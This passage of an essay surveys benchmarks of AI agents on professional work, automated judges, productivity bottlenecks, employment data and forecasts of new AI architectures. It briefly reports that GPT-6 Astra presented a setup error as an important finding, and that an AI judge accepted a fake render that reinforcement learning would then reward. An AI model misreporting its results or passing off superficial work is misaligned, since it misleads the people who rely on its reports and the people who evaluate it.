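At these budgets, trying the AI first can also cost more than it saves. Suppose a client does so and hires a freelancer if the result is unusable. At a success rate of 15.8%, an attempt saves on average $100 of a $633 fee, which is less than Fable 5's budget of $150. At 41.3%, it saves $261, but only about $83 on a median project of $200. These figures assume that cheap and expensive projects are equally likely to pass, and they ignore the client's time spent checking. Agents may also spend less than their budget. Still, if Fable 5.2's costs were similar,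 large projects seem to have become worth an attempt within those four months.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by the freelancers' working time and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as working time increased. The models could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, though a skilled person can do these quickly. They could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours.

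This result is from July, when even the best model had passed only 38 projects. Each group contained few successes, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed, though a steep one would probably have been visible. If errors accumulated with every hour of human work, a model should do far worse on a 60-hour project than on a five-hour one. The kind of work seems to matter more than how long it takes.

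### An automated judge that was too easily satisfied

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. This agent opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until it passed about as many projects by four older models as human evaluators had (3.3%). They then used it on two newer models.

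| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed more than twice as many projects as human evaluators did. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how this can happen. The client wanted a realistic image of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to discover this, and current agents are weak at that kind of software work.

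This problem affects reinforcement learning as well as measurement. If a developer used such a judge to reward a model for design work, training would reinforce whatever the judge accepted, including fake renders. The reviewing agent in the July scaffold improved the results, but it may miss the same faults for the same reason. Progress on this kind of work may therefore depend as much on better ways of checking it as on models that are better at doing it.

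### GDPval and the professionals' vote

Scores are much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Its full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants and auditors. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A task takes a professional about seven hours. Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. Other professionals in the same occupation compared deliverables without being told who had made them, and spent over an hour on each comparison.

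In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result on these 220 tasks, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI's models had improved at a roughly steady rate before that. These percentages reflect graders' preferences, and graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so even excellent work could not win every comparison.

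GDPval differs from the RLI mostly in the kind of work it covers. Its tasks mainly involve research and writing, and the results are usually documents or spreadsheets, which suit a text-trained model much better than a 3D drawing does. If the comparison with professionals is fair, generatively pretrained Transformers were already strong in 2025 at office work that comes with clear written instructions.

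Newer results are harder to compare. GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurement, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor while generating 22% fewer tokens.

The consultancy Artificial Analysis runs a separate version, GDPval-AA, which compares models' outputs directly and rates the models using the Elo system from chess. Only the difference between two Elo ratings is meaningful. On the second version of GDPval-AA, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which means that a judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time.

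Astra also did much less work on each task, using 24 turns (rounds of acting and looking at the result), while Sol used 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 used 60. It may have stopped before polishing the document. On AA-Briefcase, a test of longer projects, Astra beat Sol by about 90 points overall but got a lower rating for presentation, which fits this explanation. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI's models are getting worse at professional work. But it shows that a more capable model won't necessarily produce a better deliverable if it does less work to finish it.

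Results also depend on the judge. The original GDPval-AA used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to compare outputs, and the RLI experiment shows what an AI judge can miss. Zvi notes that Opus 5.5 rates above Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, although Fable 5.2 passed almost twice as many RLI projects. An employer who relied on only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong model for the job.

### Work with scattered files

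Accountants rarely receive a folder with exactly the documents they need. APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, tries to reproduce this. It has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes an expert around two hours. In one task, the model has to estimate what a company's payments to shareholders would be worth if the company converted to a property trust. The relevant documents are in a file system that also holds material on other companies and unfinished projects.

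Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the test in February 2026, at 30%. Brand and Burnham suspect that the test understated what the models could do, because its scaffold made them manage 79 tools, many of which were wrappers for software they already knew how to use. Mercor had also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so they may not be typical of work in the professions. An AI grader checked the answers against a list of facts, which is more reliable for a calculation than for a bathroom design.

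The AA-Briefcase benchmark uses projects that would take people several weeks and come with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria. Fable 5 cost over $31 per task.

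Weak models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results, while strong ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that only became clear from combining several sources. In an accounts department, a weak model might fail to find an invoice, while a strong one might find it but fail to notice that an email from March changes how to record it. The strong model's mistake is harder to catch because the finished work looks complete.

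### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its employees' regular work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the planning of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about the same information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

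In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. This is the share of the points on which Epoch would assess an employee that their work satisfied, not the share of tasks they completed. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision, and they suspect that the models earned many of their points on the easier items.

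In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs never produced an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, when they were the result of a mistake in the setup. The code ran and the report was presumably readable, but its main conclusion was false.

Fable 5.1 failed at a simpler task, designing a chart. It had many examples of Epoch's style, which favours clean graphics with one clear message, but its chart was cluttered with far too much information. Epoch's designer, given the same task, made a simple chart without needing to be told which features of the examples mattered.

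*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a second round with newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 had just passed 41.3% of the RLI's projects. The results are compatible because the RLI tests whether one deliverable would satisfy a client, while Epoch tested whether it could hand over a recurring task to the model.

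The test is slightly biased towards pessimism about AI, because Epoch removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try and that Epoch now partly automates. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining ones will always look hard. The result also can't be extended to office work in general, because the test has only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. But its standard is closer to a real employer's than most, since the people who set it would benefit from automating the work.

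### What a perfect score would leave open

Brand and Burnham examined the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents and concluded that even very high scores would not show that AI could replace the professions involved. All three tests give the agent one fixed request and grade one set of results. Professionals also agree on requirements with the client, respond to comments, and account for company policies and other projects that the request doesn't mention.

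GDPval and the RLI provide all the necessary information and little else. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but someone has still decided what the task is, which is part of the job.

Brand and Burnham expect systems that score highly to change these jobs the way programming agents have changed software development. People would do fewer tasks themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking. This argument is weaker for the RLI than for the other two tests, because a freelance project is fairly self-contained. A system that passed nearly every project could replace the freelancer on many commissions, except in conversations with clients, which the test leaves out.

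### Causes of failure and how fast they are shrinking

Scale Labs sorted the first agents' failures on the RLI by what was wrong with the deliverable. It found poor quality in 45.6% of cases, incomplete work in 35.7%, technical faults such as corrupt files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some failures had more than one problem. An unfinished video might result from bad software, a short time limit or an agent that didn't check the file, so these categories are a poor guide to how hard the problem will be to fix.

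In *Why AI isn't close to automating* (The Lowdown Blog, 2026), RLI researcher Jason Hausenloy attributes many of the failures to poor visual understanding and the lack of long-term memory. Poor visual understanding explains why a house could change shape from one view to the next. Memory seems less important on this test, because agents did each project separately and received no client feedback to remember, but it would matter more in a permanent job.

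AI is getting better at operating software, but how quickly depends on the software. When a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate his own tasks in February 2026, an agent copied part of an article from Google Docs to the publishing platform Substack but botched the footnotes. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he gave a 10% chance that AI could do the whole transfer by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028. Mantell and Stewart report much faster progress on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which the model has to click the right things on the screen. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. The OSWorld score of 55% suggests that AI is still unreliable at ordinary desktop work. Part of the remaining problem is the tests, because professional programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktops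 that the RLI agents use.

Developers have reduced careless mistakes fastest, sometimes without any new training. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and the squares disappeared. However, serious formatting errors in presentations fell only from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. Visual inspection also wouldn't have caught the error in Astra's experiment, because finding it required investigating why so many answers were missing.

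This and the cluttered chart are failures of judgment, and the evidence of progress in judgment is weaker. Epoch's researcher saw AI fail all his tasks in February, while the leading models met 65% of the criteria in October. The tasks were different, so these results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement. The models of November still fell short of the standard. Mantell and Stewart found that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. These skills are also hard to train with checkable rewards.

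The context an agent lacks may be somewhere in the files, or nobody may have written it down. Astra's 90-point gain over Sol on AA-Briefcase suggests that models are getting better at finding information in the files, although they started from a very low level. When the information isn't written down, an agent has to recognise that something is missing and ask the right person. None of these tests measures whether agents are improving at this, because they all require the agent to finish without help.

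## Why tasks done by AI do not translate directly into workers replaced

A firm can profit from an AI system that can't do a whole job by itself, because employees can do the rest. The share of the work left to employees then limits how much the firm can produce and determines how many employees it needs.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose AI takes over a share $s$ of an accountant's working time, instantly, at no cost and without errors. Work that used to take her 100 hours now takes $100(1-s)$, so her output can rise by a factor of at most

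$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

This is 2 when $s$ is 50%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies her output by ten, as much as going from 0% to 90% does. A small group of tasks that AI can't do can therefore prevent most of the gain.

The calculation changes if someone has to check the AI's work. Let checking take a fraction $k$ of the time the task itself used to take. The limit is then

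$$\frac{1}{1-s+ks}$$

In the reconciliation example, an hour of checking replaced four hours of work, so $k$ was 0.25.

| Share of working time automated | Output per worker, no checking | Output per worker, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.1 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.9 times |

As long as accountants check everything at this rate, output per worker can never exceed four times the old level.

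*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents working with Anthropic employees logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If they read it all, doubling the agents' output would fill their whole week with reading.

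The formula gives output per worker, which does not determine the number of workers. A firm with ten accountants and $s$ at 50% could keep five, or keep all ten and serve twice as many clients. Lower prices may bring in those clients. Upwork (2026) reports that contract starts for generative AI and creative production on its marketplace grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Freelancers' total earnings from this work therefore rose by about 65%.

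### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

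AI probably did not cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 as of April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. But developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

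Checking became the bottleneck here too. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of pull requests with a written human review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. In the formula, the company got more output partly by reducing $k$. This doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality, since developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, but security holes and code that is hard to maintain could take longer to show up.

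A pull request also needs much more work before it becomes a product that someone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. By the bottleneck calculation, releases would rise by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before. Downloads did not increase to match, so the extra releases may have been worth little to users.

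### Whether other office work will follow coding

In a widely read essay from February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer argued that law, finance and accounting would go through what programmers already had within one to five years, or sooner. He thinks AI companies focused on coding because it helps them build the next models, and that other fields see the same gains later, sometimes after about a year.

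Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, replied in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* that AI took on coding first because software is unusually easy to test, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. He adds that human checking becomes less dependable as models improve, because reviewers who rarely see an error stop looking carefully. If he is right, firms outside software will find it hard to reduce $k$ safely.

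Anthropic's internal figures allow a rough comparison between departments, because they all have access to much the same models. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* lists the changes between December 2025 and May 2026. The last column below gives the share of working time that AI would have had to take over to produce each increase, if nobody spent time checking its work.

| Output per employee | Increase | Implied share automated |
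|---|---|---|
| Code changes per engineer | 5.1 times | 80% |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 times | 68% |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 times | 41% |
| Invoices per accounts payable employee | 1.4 times | 29% |

The threefold rise in contracts suggests that large gains are not limited to code. But invoices rose least, although a program can check an invoice more easily than a contract, so testability can't fully explain the gains either. The figures are also crude, because the number of invoices depends on how much the company buys, and a fast-growing company would process more of everything per employee until it hired more staff. Anthropic sells the product in question and was preparing to list its shares, and researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned its motives for publishing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

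Even within software, the gains vary by codebase. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated gain was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause. Many accounts departments run on old systems with years of undocumented exceptions, so they may be more like the older repositories.

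### Employment, hiring and young workers

Employment figures so far give little sign that AI is replacing knowledge workers in large numbers. US unemployment was 4.1% in November 2026, half a point above its level when ChatGPT came out, according to the economist Luis Garicano in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*. AI adoption is still limited. The share of firms using AI, measured by the same US Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. In an OECD survey of employers, 11% of firms with AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms without it, according to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, a Russian news report.

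The clearest sign of change is among young workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) updates the "Canaries" series, which uses payroll records from 25,000 US firms and ranks over 730 occupations by how much of their work language models could affect. The tracked workers at these firms numbered 4.6 million in November 2022. From then until April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, which left the most exposed group about 18% behind by the end of the period. For workers of all ages the difference was small, with employment growing by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

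Economists disagree about what caused the fall in junior hiring. The original "Canaries" study found that the pattern remained after adjusting for interest rates and remote work, but Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) saw the same pattern by age in Denmark, but changes within firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't.

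The timing also weakens the case that AI is the cause. *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026), a Russian article, summarises a January 2026 paper that combined US unemployment insurance records with online career histories. In occupations exposed to AI, the risk of unemployment began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering these occupations less often. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed material found their first jobs faster and earned more. The paper doesn't rule out a later effect of AI.

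French data look different. The credit insurer Coface and a research group that studies threatened occupations found no significant link between AI exposure and job vacancies before ChatGPT. A link appeared in the third quarter of 2023 and has grown since, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, each additional ten percentage points of exposure was associated with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies within the same sector. Accounting and management is among the groups whose vacancies are 20 to 35% below what sector trends would predict. The decline was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for those requiring less than one. This need not contradict the American payroll data, since a firm can stop advertising for experienced accountants and still employ the ones it has. Coface's researchers don't claim to have isolated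 the effect of AI.

Interviews with employers suggest how such a decline could happen without many layoffs. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists spoke to people at 58 American firms that use Claude. Only two firms had eliminated a role and laid someone off as a result, while about two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* gives 11% for reduced hiring, which may be a share of the nearly 300 uses of AI that the economists catalogued rather than of firms. TechRadar also notes that the sample leaves out firms that tried Claude and gave it up.

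Nine of the firms had cut outside contractors. One financial company dropped well over a hundred foreign data processors and developers, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian report on the interviews. A firm has to describe a task precisely to outsource it, and that description is also most of what it needs to give the task to an AI system.

Contractors are not losing out everywhere, however. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Their fixed budgets were about 52% higher than those of other projects in the same line of work, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, according to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. Clients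 evidently bought a good deal of human time along with the AI. But the comparison omits projects that clients never posted because they did the work with AI themselves, and those matter most for replacement.

### Why slow replacement is hard to interpret

AI may replace workers slowly because it can't yet do their remaining tasks, or because firms, laws or habits keep people in place even though it can. A better AI technique would not by itself remove the second kind of delay.

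Firms have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, describes a firm as a network of connected processes. Speeding up one process helps little if the next can't keep up, so getting the full benefit requires redesigning the whole sequence. The people who could do that are usually busy with current work, and taking them off it reduces output in the meantime. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper came out, though OpenAI did not support the work.

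Employees can also delay automation. Under30CEO describes a company that tried to double its expert reviewers' output by automating approvals. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered bribing them with gift cards. Qubit reports that a manager at another firm complained that staff spent the ten hours a week AI saved them walking their dogs. The employer gained nothing from automating a quarter of a 40-hour week.

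Legal responsibility is a further obstacle. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) acknowledges that an occupation can survive even when AI can do many of its tasks, because institutions want an accountable human. Kahn says a firm's risks from sending out a wrong decision include lawsuits, lost licences and lost insurance cover. He also says large companies, especially in regulated industries, often can't or won't give agents access to the data they need.

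These obstacles are partly technical. An insurer that refuses to cover unchecked AI tax returns may change its mind if the error rate falls far enough. But a firm may also keep a human check long after it has stopped being useful. Recording how often the checker changes anything can help show whether the check is still needed. If accountants correct one AI reconciliation in five, the technology is still the limit. If they correct one in 5,000 and the firm still pays them to check every one, the reason is more likely law or habit.

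### Observations that would separate the causes

New firms built around AI have no old processes to redesign and no experts defending their positions. If they take customers from established firms and do the same work with a fraction of the staff, then organisation was holding the established firms back. If they end up hiring about as many accountants per client, the obstacle must be something both kinds of firm face, such as the limits of the models or the law. In Anthropic's interviews, six start-ups built around AI estimated that without it they would need four times as many employees on average. By the bottleneck calculation, AI would then be doing about 75% of the work, far more than in most firms but well short of full replacement. But these are the start-ups' own guesses, and a young company has few of the odd clients and old systems that make accounts difficult. The "Canaries" data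 can't be used to check the guesses, because it covers only firms that existed throughout the five years.

Firms' response to a better model at an unchanged price would also be informative. If firms were waiting for the technology, they should start using it for a task soon after a model becomes good enough to do it. If reorganisation was holding them up, use should grow steadily between releases, with no particular jump when a new model arrives. At one company, He and colleagues looked for jumps after three model releases. They ran the same test on an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an effect just as large. They therefore could not separate the new models' effect from the rapid growth in AI use across the company. A firm could get a clearer answer by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams and leaving the others on the old one at the same price.

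If legal requirements slow the replacement of workers, AI should take over tasks without such requirements sooner than similar tasks with them. Suppose a country requires a licensed accountant to sign certain accounts but lets anyone prepare internal ones. If AI took over the internal accounts while people still did the signed ones, and the work was equally difficult, the requirement would be the likely reason.

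Freelance markets offer another test, because a client can give the next project to an AI system without dismissing anyone. The researcher Xiang Hui said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), "There is little friction in this marketplace". The price and hours data in the OpenAI and Upwork study end in April 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, so the limits of the technology are enough to explain strong demand for freelancers up to then. By November the best agent passed about 41% of the index's projects. If clients stop hiring freelancers for the kinds of project that agents now pass, but employees who do similar work keep their jobs, organisational delay is the better explanation for why those employees haven't been replaced. If freelancers keep getting the work at the old price, agents probably still lack something that clients need and the index doesn't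 measure.

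## How long a change of technique would take

Laws and habits can slow automation whatever technique the AI uses. A missing ability could also force developers to change the technique. The delay would then depend on whether they had to replace one component of the model, add a training method, or replace the whole approach.

### Three sizes of change

Mixed attention designs are an example of replacing a component. Attention uses a lot of computing resources in long contexts, so these designs replace much of it with layers that keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each token. Such layers use fewer resources but are worse at finding an exact detail, such as an invoice number, so designers keep some full-attention layers. Fichtl and colleagues describe several such models. Jamba combines attention with Mamba, a state-space design, and needs 4 gigabytes instead of 32 to store the keys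 and values for 256,000 tokens. MiniMax-01 uses full attention in every eighth layer, and Kimi Linear in every fourth.

These models still learn to predict text, and developers can give them the same post-training. Some methods start from a pretrained Transformer and redesign only its attention layers. This can reduce the computation needed for long contexts, but the weights still stay fixed while the model is in use.

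When developers added reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to their training, they kept the Transformer, its pretrained weights and their data centres. But they had to build a large supply of tasks and programs to check the answers.

Replacing the whole approach means changing what the system learns from, what it learns to do, and usually its architecture. If a system learned only by trial and error, developers would have no use for most of the text they have collected, and they would have to work out again how large to make a model and how long to train it.

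Nobody knows which of these changes an AI would need in order to learn on the job. Updating a small set of added weights each night would be a new training method, whereas Richard Sutton wants to start again without human text. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian article about an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, Genewein writes that researchers have not agreed on whether existing architectures can overcome their weaknesses in continual learning, world modelling and forming new concepts.

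### From invention to wide use

| Change | First version | Large-scale use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba layers alongside attention | 2023 | By 2025 | About 2 years |
| Reinforcement learning for long reasoning | 2024 | 2025 | About 1 year |
| Transformers in place of LSTMs | 2017 | 2022 | About 5 years |
| Neural networks in place of hand-written rules | Late 1950s | About 2010 | About 50 years |

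An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. Researchers introduced it in 1997, and it was a standard design for language models until the Transformer replaced it. The Transformer row ends with ChatGPT, the first commercial success of the new design.

Smaller changes took less time, but the gaps depend heavily on what counts as the first version. The reasoning row starts with OpenAI's o1. According to Transformer, Sutton and Andrew Barto described an important reinforcement learning algorithm in the 1980s, and AlphaZero learned chess without human games in 2017. The change took much longer than a year if we count from either of those dates. After OpenAI showed with o1 that the method worked on a strong language model, other developers adopted it quickly.

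An idea can therefore go unused for decades, then spread through the industry in about a year once someone demonstrates it convincingly at a realistic scale. Nobody has published such a demonstration for learning on the job, so that change is probably still in the slow phase.

### What the switch from LSTMs was worth

Researchers compare training methods by how much computing power they save. If a new method needs a tenth of the computing power to match an old one, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that all improvements to language model pretraining between 2012 and 2023 together produced a gain of 22,000.

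In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They trained small Transformers with and without particular improvements, such as better ways to encode a token's position or adjust the weights. Most of these gave less than a twofold gain. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a total of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

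They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach an easy target for the loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gave

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

where 352 is the gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers, 3.7 comes from the better balance of parameters and text that Chinchilla introduced, and 2.6 covers everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total.

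The exact figures are uncertain because the largest Transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several powers of ten, so a small error in the slope would change the total a great deal. The LSTMs might also have done better with the years of tuning that Transformers have received. But the general finding that one change of architecture mattered more than many small improvements would hold even if the figures were fairly far off.

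This makes progress harder to extrapolate. Genewein's essay puts growth in training efficiency at 3 to 6 times a year over the past decade. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a rate of about 2.1 times a year, and much of that comes from an old invention whose advantage grows as budgets rise. With training budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, even if nobody invents anything, a modern model's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays the same. Anyone who extends the historical trend may therefore be counting on inventions nobody has made yet.

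A successor may also be hard to recognise. A design could look only slightly better than a Transformer, or even worse, in a small experiment and still be far better at full size. Conversely, 虎嗅网's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a Chinese article on architecture research, points out that an improvement in a small model may disappear in the largest training runs, and that several useful changes may not work together. Developers can seldom repeat a run of that size, so they have to work out from a single result which change helped.

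In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet that there was another architecture to find with "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that scaling will not lead to general intelligence. Altman's remark doesn't imply that, because a more efficient architecture would be valuable even if Transformers could eventually do everything. A 352-fold gain equals about four years of growth in training budgets. A new architecture could therefore make full replacement happen sooner, although lower loss for the same money would not by itself enable a model to learn on the job.

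### An estimate from how long Transformers have lasted

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if AI needs a new paradigm, human-level AI isn't necessarily far away. He estimated how long the next large change might take using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

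Suppose an approach has lasted $T$ years and that today is a random point in its total lifetime. The share of its lifetime that has passed is then equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than $t$ years only if that share is below $T/(T+t)$, so

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

By 2026, Transformers had lasted nine years. The chance of waiting more than nine further years for a successor is $9/18$, or one half, and the chance of waiting more than three is $9/12$, or three quarters. Alexander's median is therefore nine years, with a 25% chance of a successor within three. For a change as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gets a median of 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

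| Approach and starting date | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning, 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformers, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer neural networks, 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

All four dates come from Alexander's own list of landmarks, so the answer depends mostly on which landmark the missing discovery would resemble. The wait could be short if learning on the job needs a discovery about as big as long reasoning, but it could be most of a century if it needs one as basic as the multi-layer network.

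The list omits LSTMs, which the Transformer replaced after about 20 years. Alexander also counts any advance that is as revolutionary as the Transformer, but the wait for a particular ability can be longer. The next such advance might make models cheaper or better at video and still leave them unable to learn a client's habits.

The next approach may also exist already. Few people in 2017 could have known how much the Transformer would matter. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest this was partly because its advantage was smaller at the compute budgets of the time. A list of landmarks compiled in 2026 would likewise miss a recent paper whose importance will only become clear at a larger scale.

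Alexander considers his estimate an upper limit, because AI has many more researchers than it used to and AI systems will soon contribute too. He admits that the easiest discoveries may already have been made, but thinks growth in a field usually makes up for this. But he also says leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If so, many of the additional researchers are working on the current approach, and their number is a poor measure of the effort going into finding another.

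He compares his 25% chance of a discovery within three to five years with the short timelines of people who think language models are enough. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that needing a new paradigm proves there will be a long delay. But by the same calculation, there is a 75% chance that a successor to the Transformer will take more than three years, and a 31% chance that it will take more than 20.

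### Predicting states instead of words

Yann LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers. A second network takes those numbers, together with a proposed action, and predicts the numbers for a later observation. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual numbers, with safeguards to keep the first network from giving every observation the same numbers, which would make prediction trivial. The system never has to predict each pixel or word, so it can ignore details that don't matter. To choose an action, it can predict the results of several and pick the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

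The main results come from robotics. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, on over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot data. In controlled laboratories, it completed 65 to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, according to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), an Italian article. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that a newer JEPA raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve contact between objects, but only from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

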